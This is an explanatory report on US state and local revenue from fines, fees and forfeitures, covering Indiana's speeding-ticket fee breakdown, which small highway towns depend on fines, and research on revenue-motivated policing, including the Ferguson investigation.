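# Public finances that depend on human rule-breaking and what automation does to them

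## What are fines, fees and forfeitures, and how does a ticket become public money?

Enforcement revenue is money a government receives because someone broke a rule. It includes speeding and parking fines, the fees that courts add to them, late penalties, forfeited bail and property that police seize. By the Census Bureau's measure, American state and local governments collected $12.9 billion of it in 2021, about 0.3 percent of their general revenue (Tax Policy Center, *How do state and local revenues from fines, fees, and forfeitures work?*). Most governments get little of their revenue this way, but a few small towns beside major highways depend on it.

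Unlike a tax on income or property, this revenue shrinks when people follow the rules, and machines increasingly influence how people behave. Speed cameras catch offences that no officer would have seen. Robotaxis carry passengers without a human driver who might speed, and software can pay a bill or file a form before the deadline. The effect on public budgets depends on which payments come from rule-breaking and who keeps them.

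### Telling the payments apart

A fine is a sum that a government charges as punishment for breaking a rule. A court fee pays for courts or other services, and the offender owes it on top of the fine. Forfeiture means that the government keeps property or bail money because of an alleged or proven offence. Police can seize property that they merely believe is connected to a crime. A user charge is a price for the lawful use of something public. A tax is a compulsory payment that people owe without having broken a rule or received a particular service in return.

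Fines and court fees appear on the same bill but have different purposes. *Following the Money on Fines and Fees* (Boddupalli and Mucciolo, 2022), a study for the nonprofit research organisation the Urban Institute, describes fines as a response to the violation, meant to punish and deter. Fees are meant to raise money and may bear no relation to how serious the offence was. The study calls them "essentially a tax on those who come into contact with the court system".

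A driver who feeds a parking meter pays a user charge, which buys time at the kerb and can be avoided by leaving, while a driver who is ticketed after the meter runs out pays a fine and gets nothing in return. Part of the ticket money may go to a different government. Every parking fine in New York City includes a $15 criminal justice surcharge for the state, according to the city's *DOF Parking Violation Codes*.

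Tolls are slightly harder to classify, because a notice for an unpaid toll can include both the toll and a violation fee. The toll is still a user charge even when paid late, and only the fee is enforcement revenue. Indiana has a special rule for toll violations in Clark County, on its southern border. A court that enters judgment against the driver must set the judgment amount at $35 or more, according to the statute's text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

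A congestion charge, which drivers pay to enter a crowded district, is a user charge because anyone who pays it may lawfully drive in. It resembles a fine more than a toll does, since the city wants fewer people to pay it, but only the penalty for driving in without paying is a fine. One way to tell fines from user charges is to imagine that everybody obeys every rule. Revenue from parking tickets, toll violation fees and evasion penalties would fall to zero, while meter payments, tolls and congestion charges would still come in and might rise as evaders began to pay.

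A payment's official name is a poor guide to whether it is a user charge or enforcement revenue. Indiana adds a $20 "judicial salaries fee" to nearly every court case. A landlord who sues a tenant for damages pays it to use the court, while a speeder pays it because of the speeding, so the same fee is a user charge in the first case and enforcement revenue in the second. The Governmental Accounting Standards Board, which sets accounting standards for American state and local governments, blurs the distinction further by classing fines as "charges for services", on the reasoning that a public programme directly affects the people who pay them.

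Official statistics draw the boundary differently again. According to *Data Sources, Definitions, and Methodology*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, the Census Bureau counts penalties for violating the law, court fees that follow a conviction, forfeited bail, and restitution to victims where the government collects it. The Bureau leaves out penalties for late taxes, library fines and the proceeds of selling confiscated property, so its totals miss some money that comes from rule-breaking. Boddupalli and Mucciolo point out that the totals also don't separate fines from fees or forfeitures, so they don't show how much speeding tickets alone raise nationally.

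### One speeding ticket in Indiana

Indiana publishes an unusually complete schedule of what each offender owes and where each dollar goes, so a reader can trace all the money from a single ticket.

An officer stops a driver for speeding and hands over a citation with a court date. If a camera detects the speeding, the notice typically goes by post to the vehicle's registered owner. In Clark County in 2026, every speeding violation that does not require special treatment costs $175, whether the driver was slightly or well over the limit. The driver can admit the violation and pay, contest it in court, or ask the prosecutor for a deferral, which keeps the ticket off the driving record.

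Most of the $175 is fees. Under the statute on FindLaw, a driver who admits an ordinary moving violation by the court date owes a fine of at most $35.50, plus court costs. The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Indiana Trial Court Fee Manual*, current through the 2025 legislative session, lists $139 in fees for an infraction and another 50 cents for a traffic offence, which with the maximum fine comes to exactly $175. The City of Terre Haute's *Traffic Costs, Fines & Fees* lists a speeding ticket at $145 and second and subsequent moving offences at $5.50 each, which suggests that the fine there is only $5.50 and the other 96 percent of the ticket is fees.

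Drivers with earlier moving violations risk a higher fine if they contest a ticket and lose. A driver with no other moving violation in that county in the past five years still faces a maximum fine of $35.50 after losing in court. The maximum rises to $250.50 with one earlier violation and to $500 with two or more. These higher maximums don't apply to repeat offenders who admit the violation on time, so the people with the worst records have the strongest financial reason to pay without contesting the ticket. The Indiana Courts' *Indiana Rules of Trial Procedure* allow a driver who loses in a city or town court to have a completely new trial in a county-level court if the driver demands one within 15 days.

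In Clark County, a driver who neither pays nor appears has 30 days after the first court date before the court notifies the Bureau of Motor Vehicles. The driver then loses the right to drive until the ticket is paid off, but the court does not issue an arrest warrant. Courts that have adopted a local rule allowing it can also add a $25 late fee, which goes to the county or city.

Once the driver pays, the court clerk divides the money. The table applies the percentages from the Indiana Office of Court Services to a $175 ticket, first in a county-level court and then in a city-run court.

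| Part of the ticket | Amount | Who gets it in a county-level court | Who gets it in a city court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine | $35.50 | State | State |
| Court costs | $70.00 | State $49.00, county $18.90, cities and towns $2.10 | State $38.50, county $14.00, city $17.50 |
| Automated record keeping | $20.00 | State | State |
| Judicial salaries | $20.00 | State | State $15.00, city $5.00 |
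| Jury | $6.00 | County | County |
| Document storage | $5.00 | County | City |
| Police training | $4.00 | County fund, on which police agencies make claims | City fund, on which police agencies make claims |
| Five smaller fees, including public defence and DNA processing | $14.50 | State | State |
| **Total** | **$175.00** | **State $139.00, county $33.90, cities and towns $2.10** | **State $123.50, county $20.00, city $31.50** |

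A city with its own court thus takes in $31.50 from a ticket that would otherwise bring cities and towns $2.10, or perhaps $6.10 if the local police get the training money. Of that $31.50, $17.50 goes to the city's general fund and the rest is set aside for record keeping, court operations and police training. The $2.10 is a 3 percent share of court costs, which the statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, reserves for cities and towns that have a police force and prosecute at least half of their ordinance violations in the county's courts.

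Deferral changes how the money is divided much more. In Clark County it costs $192.50, which is $17.50 more than the ticket, and the prosecutor dismisses the citation after six months without another violation. Up to $112 of that is what Indiana calls "user's fees", which go to a county or city fund. These fees are still enforcement revenue, since only a driver with a citation has any reason to pay them. The state gets no fine. A deferred ticket is therefore worth at least $112 to a county, compared with $33.90 for a ticket paid in the ordinary way, although the law restricts how the county may spend the money.

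Other states add fees to small fines in much the same way. California's lowest speeding fine is $35, but *How Much Is a Speeding Ticket in California?* (Gula and Moore) estimates the full bill at $234. Kentucky adds $150, some of which supports trust funds for brain and spinal cord injuries. In a $117.50 ticket itemised by South Dakota's judiciary, the largest share, $39, goes to local schools, while $30 goes to police training and $23.50 to court automation. Boddupalli and Mucciolo found mandatory fees on speeding tickets in every state except Montana.

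Matt Pierce, a Democratic state representative, traced the build-up in Indiana to the mid-1990s, when making "the bad actors pay" was popular (Northeast Indiana Public Radio, 2023). Lawmakers may yet revise the schedule, since a March 2026 law urges a comprehensive study of all the state's court fees and fines (Pickett, 2026, *2026 Legislative Update*).

### Why it matters who keeps the money

The figures in the Indiana table depend on whether a city or town has a municipal court, which it runs itself to hear minor matters such as traffic offences and violations of local ordinances. Twenty-eight states allow these courts, according to the Reason Foundation. If a city has one, most of the fine typically goes straight into the city budget. Otherwise, its officers' tickets go to a county court, and the city usually receives a small fraction of the proceeds.

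Indiana is stricter than that general pattern. The state takes the fine for violations of state traffic law even when a city court hears the case. A city with a court instead gets money from deferral fees and from its 25 percent share of court costs, compared with 3 percent for cities without a court. The Reason Foundation puts the deferral fees at around $200 a ticket, all of it for the city. The state's schedule suggests that the city keeps less than that for moving violations, because $70 of the deferral price is a court cost that the city has to share. If an officer cites a driver under a city ordinance instead of state law, the whole penalty goes to the city.

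The share of a ticket that a government keeps matters because the same government may decide how many officers to put on traffic duty. A city that keeps $2 from each ticket has almost no financial reason to want more of them, but one that keeps $31.50 has some reason, and cities with their own courts collect considerably more. Judges can have a similar conflict of interest. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927) the US Supreme Court held that a judge with a financial stake in the outcome of cases violates defendants' constitutional rights, and federal courts have since applied the principle to some courts that depend on fines for their budgets.

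Money can also bypass the general budget and go directly to enforcement agencies. Boddupalli and Mucciolo traced where the money from an ordinary speeding ticket goes under the statutes and constitutions of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, as of October 2021. In at least 43 states, some of it goes to a court or law enforcement fund. Seventeen states send part of the fine to these funds and 39 send part of the added fees, with some doing both.

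The 43 states have very different arrangements, because a state counts however small the portion. Maine counts even though it sends 94 percent of the fine to its general fund and only 6 percent to a fund for police agencies. The study also found no meaningful relationship between a state's allocation rules and the amount its governments raise from fines, fees and forfeitures. This is evidence against the idea that earmarking alone drives enforcement, but it is limited because the comparison left out local rules, such as those that let a city court keep money. Legislators can also appropriate money from the general fund back to the police later.

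Forfeiture is the most direct way for an agency to keep the money it raises. The Tax Policy Center reports that police departments in 32 states can keep between 80 and 100 percent of the proceeds from property they seize. A few states forbid this, but their police sometimes get around the ban by handing the property to the federal government, which returns a share to the local agency under a programme called equitable sharing.

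### Money charged, money collected and money left over

A court that orders 1,000 drivers to pay $175 each will collect less than $175,000, because some drivers cannot pay and others ignore the bill. Boddupalli and Mucciolo cite a conservative estimate of more than $27 billion in outstanding court debt nationwide. That debt has built up over many years, so it is not directly comparable with the $16 billion that state and local governments took in from all fines, fees and forfeitures in fiscal year 2019. San Francisco wrote off over $32 million of court debt in 2018 when it abolished its local fees on people leaving the justice system.

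When someone pays only part of what they owe, West Virginia distributes the money to funds in a ranked order, so the lowest-ranked funds go short. The first dollars go to a regional jail fund, the next to the magistrate courts, and later ones to a fund for bad cheques.

Collecting fines and fees also costs money, so net revenue (what remains after the cost of enforcement) can be much lower than gross revenue (everything the government takes in). A 2019 study by Matthew Menendez and colleagues at the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, found that the New Mexico and Texas localities it examined spent between $0.41 and $1.17 on court hearings and jail for each dollar they raised in fines and fees. The net result ranged from a gain of 59 cents per dollar raised to a loss of 17 cents. The true costs were higher, because the calculation left out warrants, arrests, licence suspensions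 and probation.

Those ratios come from cases that involve hearings and jail, and they would badly overstate the cost to the government of a speeding ticket paid online the same week. For routine tickets, the larger costs are probably the officer's time on the road or the camera contract. Even so, one government can lose money on enforcement while another profits. When a driver pays $175 in an Indiana county court, the county clerk collects the money and $139 goes to the state, so a fee that looks worthwhile to state legislators may bring the county very little.

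## How much do governments depend on this money, and which ones?

American state and local governments raised $13.9 billion from fines, fees and forfeitures in fiscal year 2022, about 0.3 percent of their general revenue, according to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's *Five Facts about Fines and Fees Revenues*. Local governments took in $8.3 billion, or $24.77 per resident, according to the Reason Foundation's analysis of Census Bureau data. That was 0.38 percent of their general revenue.

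This money used to make up a larger share of state and local revenue. The Tax Policy Center calculates that state and local governments collected an average of $18.7 billion a year from 2009 to 2013, adjusted for inflation, or 0.6 percent of their general revenue. Local collections stayed between $8.6 billion and $9.0 billion a year from 2013 to 2020, not adjusted for inflation, while budgets grew. They fell to $7.6 billion in 2021, after the pandemic had slowed courts and policing, and had recovered about half the loss by 2022.

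The 2022 totals are still the standard ones, and Pew, a nonprofit research organisation, was using the $13.9 billion figure in July 2026. The Census Bureau surveys every government only in years ending in 2 and 7. Its *2024 State & Local Government Finance Datasets and Tables* are more recent but use a sample of 18,295 local governments, according to the bureau's *How the Data Are Collected*. Local general revenue had reached $2.46 trillion by 2024, according to the Lincoln Institute's *Local General Revenues by Source, by State, 2024*, so local fines would have had to grow to about $9.4 billion to keep their 2022 share.

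### What the totals miss

The Census category leaves out library fines, tax penalties, sales of confiscated property, processing fees, and the charges people pay for their own probation or time in jail. Graham and Makowsky (2021), in *Local Government Dependence on Criminal Justice Revenue and Emerging Constraints*, note that these fees and charges are often far larger than the fine, and conclude that the category regularly understates law enforcement revenue. Seized property probably explains little of the shortfall nationally. They cite a 2007 estimate of about $3 per resident, compared with the roughly $25 per resident that local governments collect from everything the category includes.

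The category seems to include some money that isn't a penalty for breaking a rule. By the Fines and Fees Justice Center's reading of the Census data, three Texas school districts (Barbers Hill, Gregory-Portland and Houston) each raised more than $20 million in "fines and fees" in 2022, which is more than ordinary tickets are likely to produce. Together they account for at least 6 percent of the $998.9 million that the Reason Foundation reports for all local governments in Texas, so the state's total may overstate how much its drivers and defendants pay.

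FRED's *Government current transfer receipts*, a table of Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) data, gives a national total twice as large as the Census figure. It shows that people paid state and local governments $27.4 billion in fines in 2022 and $28.8 billion in 2024. Between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, the Census total fell by 17 percent while the BEA total rose by 11 percent. A broader definition could explain why the BEA total is higher, but it doesn't easily explain growth in years when courts were running at reduced capacity, so the Census total looks like the safer guide to changes over time. Even the BEA total would be only about 0.6 percent of state and local general revenue.

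Local governments depend on fines much more in some states than in others. Arkansas has the highest average at 0.78 percent of local general revenue, followed by Illinois at 0.73 percent, and Nebraska has the lowest at 0.03 percent. Eight of the ten highest states are in the South or South-Central region, and the other two are Illinois and New York. New York collects the most per resident, $75.81, which comes to roughly $1.5 billion statewide for a population of about 19.7 million. New York City alone collects about four-fifths of that. Because these averages count only local revenue, a state can have a low figure even if its residents pay a lot in fines. In Indiana, for example, most of the money from a ticket goes to the state government.

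### A few hundred dependent governments

Census Bureau data are a poor way to find individual towns that depend on fines, because the Bureau estimates figures for many governments that don't reply to its survey. *Taxation by Citation*, a 2026 Reason Foundation report by Nastasi, Reynolds-Tanner and colleagues, instead uses the audited fiscal 2023 accounts of 8,054 cities and 2,478 counties. It compares each government's fines with its "general revenues", which in these accounts are mostly taxes and unrestricted grants and exclude the fines themselves.

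About 7,400 of those governments had usable figures, and on average they collected 2 cents in fines for every dollar of general revenues. The Reason Foundation found that 275 of them (238 cities and 37 counties), or fewer than 4 percent, collected more than 10 cents. Sixty-eight cities collected more than 30 cents, and 42, fewer than 1 percent of the cities, collected more than 50 cents. In 13 cities, fines equalled or exceeded general revenues.

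Nearly three-quarters of the 238 cities are in five states: Louisiana (57), Georgia (35), Tennessee (33), Illinois (24) and Oklahoma (23). Louisiana also has more than half of the cities above 50 cents, but it ranks ninth among the states by average local reliance because its most dependent towns are too small to raise the state average much.

These counts depend heavily on whose accounts the researchers could obtain. In an earlier count, which Graham and Makowsky reproduce, Mike Maciag found 583 local governments that drew more than 10 percent of general revenues from fines in fiscal year 2017 or 2018. The drop from 583 to 275 is weak evidence of progress because the newer dataset seems to miss many of these governments. Maciag found 90 in Texas, where the Reason Foundation examined only 355 cities and 184 counties and found 18. He also found 44 in Arkansas, which has the highest average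 reliance in the country but isn't among the eight states with the most dependent cities in the newer dataset. Maciag left out governments with less than $100,000 in fines, which should have made his count smaller.

The figure of 275 is better read as a minimum, because it seems to leave out Anacoco, Louisiana. By Census figures, the village raised over 90 percent of its budget from fines and fees in 2022, which should have put it at or near the top of the Reason Foundation's ranking, but it isn't among the 25 highest. Ferguson, Missouri, the best-known case of a city relying on fines, probably no longer belongs in such a count. According to ITEP's *How Do Legal Fines and Fees Work?*, it got less than 1 percent of its revenue from criminal fines and fees in 2024.

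The most dependent governments are mostly in the bottom quarter by population, which for cities in the dataset means fewer than about 2,655 residents. Part of the reason is that the same ticket revenue makes up a larger share of a small government's budget. A police force that brings in $150 from each of ten tickets a day raises about $550,000 a year. That is about 55 cents per resident in a city of a million people, but nearly $1,400 per resident in a village of 400, where it could pay for most of the government.

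A village of 400 can't produce that many tickets from its own drivers, so it relies on highway traffic. The Tax Policy Center lists six small places that got more than half of their general revenue from fines, fees and forfeitures in each of 2007, 2012 and 2017. All six are near major highways, and each spent at least a third of its budget on law enforcement in 2017. In the Reason Foundation's data, 41 cities collected more than $500 per resident in fiscal 2023. Graham and Makowsky take such amounts as a sign that most of the money comes from out-of-towners, who also can't vote against the officials who fine them.

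Small towns also have fewer other ways to raise money. According to Pew, every state restricts the taxes its cities and counties can levy, and a town with few shops and cheap houses gets little from the taxes it is allowed. Graham and Makowsky describe dependence on fines as partly opportunity and partly "necessity born of limited alternatives". Necessity can't be the whole explanation, because thousands of small towns face the same limits and collect very little in fines. The opportunity comes from the highway and from having a municipal court, which the Reason Foundation describes as one of the strongest institutional predictors of reliance on fines.

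### Henderson, Louisiana, and the two reliance ratios

Henderson has about 1,785 residents and lies beside Interstate 10, at the western end of the bridge across the Atchafalaya Basin. In fiscal 2023 the town took in $1,510,945 in fines and forfeitures, or 41.6 percent of its total revenue of $3,632,988. The Reason Foundation's dataset gives Henderson a ratio of 1.34 because it divides the same fines by general revenues, which are smaller than total revenue.

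Accounting standards class fines as charges for services, so they don't count as general revenues, even if the town can spend them on whatever it likes. Without fines, Henderson's total is $2,122,043, which would give a ratio of 0.71. The standards also exclude grants that the town has to spend on a specific purpose and other charges for services, which removes almost another $1 million. That leaves general revenues of $1,129,293, and the $1,510,945 in fines is 1.34 times that amount.

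A town with a ratio above 1 can therefore still get most of its money from sources other than fines, as Henderson did with 58 percent. The Census Bureau defines "general revenue" much more broadly, including fines and every kind of grant but excluding utility, liquor store and insurance trust revenue. A Census-based share is thus usually closer to the 41.6 percent than to the 1.34, and the national average of 0.38 percent can't be compared directly with the 10-cent threshold.

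The choice of ratio can change which government looks more dependent. The table shows five places that the Reason Foundation studied in detail.

| Government | Fines and forfeitures, fiscal 2023 | Share of total revenue | Fines per dollar of general revenues | Fines per resident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Henderson, Louisiana | $1,510,945 | 41.6% | $1.34 | $847 |
| Poulan, Georgia | $426,447 | 49.0% | $1.31 | $554 |
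| Seat Pleasant, Maryland | $4,206,572 | 24.7% | $1.09 | $926 |
| Stringtown, Oklahoma | $388,695 | 41.4% | $0.90 | $955 |
| Turner County, Georgia | $5,615,457 | 35.9% | $0.74 | $712 |

Seat Pleasant looks much more dependent on fines than Turner County when fines are compared with general revenues, but much less dependent when they are compared with total revenue. This is because more than a third of Seat Pleasant's money comes from charges for services, which count towards total revenue but not general revenues. The share of total revenue is the more natural measure of what a government would lose if people stopped breaking rules. The ratio to general revenues better shows how hard it would be to replace the fines with taxes. Henderson, for example, would have to raise its general revenues by 134 percent to replace its fines.

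Some small governments may not follow the definitions. In the dataset, Linndale, Ohio, has 276 residents and a ratio of 0.94, with about $2.5 million in fines, licences and permits against $2.6 million in general revenues. According to Census figures, the village raised over 90 percent of its budget from fines and fees in 2022. If that is roughly right, fines and fees should be at least nine times all other revenue, so the $2.6 million in general revenues probably includes the fines.

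Fines' share of total revenue is also a flawed measure, because it changes whenever other revenue does. Henderson received $601,726 in federal grants in fiscal 2023, and without them fines would have been about half of its revenue. An investigation by *The Advocate*, a Louisiana newspaper, put the share at about 85 percent for fiscal 2018, when the town raised $8,433 in property taxes and $190,386 in sales taxes. By 2023 the town's tax revenue had grown to $892,770, but only $16,182 of that, about $9 per resident, came from property taxes.

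Henderson's mayor, Sherbin Collette, defended the tickets on safety grounds and told the newspaper, "We don't have many resources". The town's accounts suggest it may not need all of the money. Its combined fund balances grew by about $1.02 million in fiscal 2023, to $5.4 million. All else equal, Henderson could have lost two-thirds of its fine revenue that year without drawing on its savings. Its general fund alone held $3.4 million that the town had not assigned to any purpose, more than two years' worth of fines.

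In Henderson, Louisiana, the same people control the budget and the tickets to an unusual degree. In Louisiana's mayor's courts, a town's mayor can sit as judge. The Louisiana Judicial College recommends that the mayor appoint a magistrate instead once court revenue exceeds 10 percent of the town's revenue, but Henderson has chosen not to. The town's assistant police chief pleaded guilty after prosecutors brought charges in 2013 over an illegal quota scheme that paid officers a higher hourly wage if they wrote at least two tickets an hour.

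### Turner County, Georgia

A government can become just as dependent without any scandal. Turner County has 7,882 residents and lies on Interstate 75, a main route to and from Florida. It collected $5.6 million in fines and forfeitures in fiscal 2023, more than the $4.2 million it raised in property taxes. From 2009 to 2012, it collected just over $2 million a year from traffic tickets.

The sheriff, Andy Hester, traces the heavy enforcement to the 1990s, when many people were dying on the interstate and an earlier sheriff sent out traffic units to slow drivers down. Hester confirmed in 2014 that the office was issuing 10,000 to 13,000 traffic violations a year. As the Reason Foundation acknowledges, the revenue may well be incidental to saving lives, but the county's budget still depends on it. If every driver on that stretch kept to the limit, the enforcement would have achieved its purpose,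 and the county would lose more than a third of its revenue.

Taxpayers fund most of the cost of policing in most places, but in a small minority fines also bring in a large share of what enforcement costs. Turner County's fines equalled 80 percent of its spending on public safety, and Henderson's exceeded its public safety spending by about a quarter. Graham and Makowsky cite a national comparison, based on 2012 Census data, that combined each county government's figures with those of the cities within its borders. Fines and forfeitures equalled 7.4 percent of spending on police and courts in the middle fifth of counties, and about half in the top 5 percent.

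### Large sums in big cities

Most places that depend on fines raise little money by national standards. New York City collected $1.2 billion in fines and fees in 2022, about 800 times as much as Henderson collected the following year, and no other American government passed $1 billion. The city took in about a seventh of all local fine revenue in the country. Yet its 2021 collections of $1.0 billion were only 0.9 percent of its general revenue. The city's general fund grew to $117.7 billion in revenues and other financing sources in fiscal 2025, according to the NYC Comptroller, so collecting $1.2 billion again would provide about 1 percent of it.

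In 2021, Chicago depended on fines more than any other city with over 300,000 people, according to the Tax Policy Center. It raised $226 million from them, or 2.4 percent of its general revenue. ITEP, a tax policy institute, reports nearly $316 million for 2024, which it puts at about 7 percent of the city's general fund. The amount grew, but most of the difference between the two percentages comes from comparing fines with the general fund instead of general revenue. As a share of 2021 general revenue, $316 million would have been about 3.4 percent. The general fund is smaller and pays for everyday services such as policing, so the 7 percent figure gives a better idea of how much a sudden loss would hurt.

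The national totals for local governments above exclude Washington, DC, which raised $145 million in 2021. That is more than $200 for each of its roughly 670,000 residents, well above the figures for New York and Chicago that year and about a quarter of Henderson's. Los Angeles has nearly six times as many people as Washington but raised $105 million, or about $27 per resident.

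## Do governments enforce more when they need money?

Heavy dependence on fines, like Turner County's, doesn't prove that police write tickets to raise money. Enforcement is revenue-motivated when it rises or shifts because a government wants money, not because offences or dangers have changed. To detect it, researchers look for places whose finances changed while their roads and drivers stayed much the same.

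Most of these studies find that tickets or fine revenue rise after a government loses other income. The sums are usually small, and the evidence is strongest for cities that keep the money from their own tickets.

### When tax revenue falls

An early test, *Red Ink in the Rearview Mirror* (Garrett and Wagner, 2009), followed 96 North Carolina counties from 1990 to 2003, controlling for demographic and economic differences. Counties issued more tickets in the year after their revenue fell, but they didn't issue significantly fewer after it rose.

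Garrett and Wagner estimate that when a county's revenue decline became 10 percent steeper, the growth rate of its tickets rose by 6.4 percent. If tickets would otherwise have grown by 5 percent that year, they would grow by about 5.3 percent instead. The Reason Foundation reports the result as a 6.4 percent increase in the number of tickets, which would be a much larger effect.

North Carolina is also an odd place to find a revenue motive, because its constitution gives the proceeds of fines to the public schools in the county where the offence happened. Police in Wake Forest have said that the town gets only $5 of a $190 ticket, according to the newsletter North Carolina Rabbit Hole. Charlotte-Mecklenburg Schools told the newsletter that its fine money, $1.3 million in fiscal 2020, arrives as part of the county's overall appropriation. A county short of money could perhaps still benefit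 indirectly, by letting fines cover more of what it gives the schools.

California counties have a more direct stake, since they receive about 40 percent of traffic fine revenue. Min Su (2020) analysed 57 of them from 2004 to 2015 in *Taxation by Citation?* (not the Reason Foundation report of the same title). After a county lost 10 percentage points of tax revenue, its traffic fines rose the next year by 40 to 42 cents per resident, or about 10 percent of the $4.16 average. As in North Carolina, fines didn't fall after tax revenue grew.

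The extra fines could hardly have repaired the budget. An additional 42 cents per resident would offset a 10 percent tax loss only in a county that collected $4.20 per resident in taxes, and no real county collects so little. Su also measured the money collected rather than the number of tickets, so some of the increase could have come from higher surcharges or more aggressive collection of old debts. That would be a response to lost revenue, but it wouldn't mean that police had stopped more drivers.

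Fines may stay high after a fiscal crisis because of the arrangements a city has made to collect them. *The Price of Taxation by Citation*, a study of three Georgia cities by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, suggests that these arrangements can become entrenched and keep producing revenue.

Fines did fall as the economy recovered from the Great Recession. Carpenter, Lawson and Deuser (2021), in *What the Great Recession Revealed About Taxation by Citation*, followed 1,471 cities from 2005 to 2017. On average, fines as a share of general revenue rose to a peak in 2009 and 2010 and then declined. Falling general revenue could have raised the share by itself, but the dollar amounts followed the same pattern. By 2017 about half of the increase since 2005 had disappeared. A decline that slow might not show up in the North Carolina and California studies, which looked at what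 happened the year after revenue grew.

At its peak, the share was only 0.17 percentage points above its lowest level, or $170 for every $100,000 of revenue. The response may have been stronger in the small towns that depend most on fines, but few of them are in the data. The study included only cities that appeared in the Census figures every year, which averaged about 80,000 residents, compared with about 8,400 for those left out. It also has no comparison group of cities that escaped the recession, so other national changes in those years could have produced the same pattern. For example, public scrutiny after the 2014 protests in Ferguson may explain some of the later decline.

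In a study cited by Carpenter and colleagues, Akheil Singla and colleagues found no significant relationship between fine revenue and a city's fiscal condition in 93 California cities from 2010 to 2014. But effects as small as those in the recession data would be hard to detect with so few cities and years.

### Whether the city keeps the money

If money drives enforcement, a budget loss should increase ticketing more in a city that keeps its ticket revenue. Indiana is a good place to test this because a city there keeps far more of the money from each ticket if it has its own court.

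Indiana also has a tax rule under which cities learn how much property tax they can collect only after finishing their budgets. The amount is often less than they had planned on, and some cities have lost as much as 48 percent. *Does revenue-motivated policing alter who receives traffic citations?* (Mughan and Singla, 2023) compared these losses with court records of traffic tickets. Larger losses led police to write more tickets, but only in cities with a municipal court.

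This is the most convincing evidence of a revenue motive in the statistical studies, because nobody chose these losses. Tax revenue, by contrast, can fall because residents voted for lower taxes, even if the city isn't short of money. Cities without a court also provide a useful comparison, since they can need money too but have little to gain from tickets. However, a city that lost heavily one year might expect to lose again the next, so the losses weren't always a surprise. Indiana cities also decide for themselves whether to have a court, and those that keep one may already be more willing to use fines.

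Judges in these cities seem to respond to budget losses too. They can suspend the licence of a driver who hasn't paid, and the threat of suspension is meant to make people pay. For each 1 percent increase in the revenue a city needed, judges waited three fewer days before suspending a licence, according to Mughan and Singla's own summary of the research.

Having a municipal court is associated with higher fine revenue in American cities. Mughan (2020), in *Municipal Reliance on Fine and Fee Revenues*, combined a dataset of all American municipal courts with city finances from 2009 to 2016. The Reason Foundation reports that cities with a court collect 62 to 98 percent more fine revenue than similar cities without one, though the top of the range is 102 percent in Mughan's introduction. A court more than doubles fine revenue in cities with fewer than about 7,000 residents and increases it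 by around 38 percent in cities with more than about 38,000.

A city's fine revenue could double in this way without any extra traffic stops, because a court also brings in more money from tickets that police would have written anyway. Mughan's finding about property taxes is better evidence of a financial motive. Fine revenue falls as property tax revenue per resident rises, but only in cities with a court.

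The causation could still run the other way, since a city that wants more fine revenue might set up a court to get it. Mughan tries to address this by using differences in state law, counting 13 states that require cities to have a court and 14 that let cities choose. A court also isn't guaranteed to make a profit. Eight Indiana courts closed in 2011 and 2012, and city councils often cited financial reasons.

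A city with a court can also keep more of each ticket by passing local ordinances that duplicate state traffic law. Carmel, Indiana, was sued for doing this.

### How the pressure reached officers in Ferguson

Ferguson, Missouri, shows how a city's budget problem can affect officers on patrol. The U.S. Department of Justice investigated the city of about 21,000 people after a police officer shot and killed Michael Brown there in August 2014. Its report, *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015), draws on thousands of emails and other electronic records and on interviews with half of the city's officers.

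In March 2010 the finance director sent the police chief, Thomas Jackson, an email that mentioned a substantial shortfall in sales tax and said it would be hard to raise much more the following year "unless ticket writing ramps up significantly before the end of the year". Jackson replied that he could aim for the forecast of $1.5 million and was considering shift schedules that would put more officers on the street and increase traffic enforcement. Soon afterwards the department moved its patrol officers to 12-hour shifts. These make it harder for officers to get to know a neighbourhood, but investigators found no evidence that the department had considered this. In 2013 the finance director asked Jackson whether the police could deliver a 10 percent increase in court fees, and Jackson said they could try.

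The city collected $1.41 million in fines and fees in fiscal 2011, then exceeded its targets in each of the next two years. It budgeted for $1.92 million in 2012 and collected $2.11 million, then budgeted for $2.11 million in 2013 and collected $2.46 million. For 2015 it budgeted for $3.09 million, or 23 percent of general fund revenue, up from 12 percent in 2010. Fines and fees accounted for more than three-quarters of the general fund growth the city expected over those five years. Officials had blamed a sales tax shortfall in 2010, but the targets kept rising through 2015.

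Supervisors passed the pressure on to officers. The court sent them a monthly list of how many tickets each officer had written, and some posted it inside the police station. One supervisor warned that the department would consider these numbers when it filled a detective's job. Many states ban formal ticket quotas, though the Reason Foundation considers the bans largely ineffective against this kind of enforcement. Officers in Ferguson often wrote three or four citations in a single stop, and at least once wrote 14. A senior commander told investigators that officers knew to charge people under city law instead of state law when a fine was likely, so the city would get the money.

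The municipal court did little to restrain the police, because it was part of the police department. Its staff reported to Jackson, and the city council appointed the judge for two-year terms. When the court couldn't keep up with its growing caseload, the city manager asked for more staff and told the council that the extra revenue would more than cover the cost.

In 2013 the court issued over 9,000 arrest warrants, largely in cases that had begun with minor offences such as parking violations. In 2007 one woman received two citations and a $151 fine, plus fees, for parking illegally. She was sometimes homeless in the years that followed, and each time she missed a court date or payment, the court added new charges. By the end of 2014 she had spent six days in jail and paid $550, and she still owed $541.

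Ferguson issued nearly 50 percent more citations in the year to June 2014 than in the year to June 2011, while charges for assault, drunk driving and theft stayed about the same. Its officials put their revenue motive in writing, whereas in most places researchers have to infer one from statistics. One city isn't enough to establish how common the practice is, especially since federal investigators examined Ferguson because of a police shooting and the protests that followed.

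### Could drivers simply be breaking more rules?

Poor towns might write more tickets because people there commit more violations. A driver who is short of money may put off fixing a broken light or renewing a registration. Permanent differences between rich and poor towns can't explain an increase in tickets within the same town, but a local slump could reduce tax revenue and increase violations at the same time.

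State troopers enforce the same speeding laws as town police but don't work for the town, so comparing the two can help show whether a town's need for money affects enforcement. *Political Economy at Any Speed* (Makowsky and Stratmann, 2007) used records of speeding tickets and warnings from across Massachusetts, excluding Boston, in April and May 2001. Officers had a lot of discretion. They fined 46 percent of the drivers they stopped for speeding and warned the rest. State law sets a formula for the fine, but officers tended to charge more than the formula for drivers less than about 17 miles per hour over the limit and less for faster ones.

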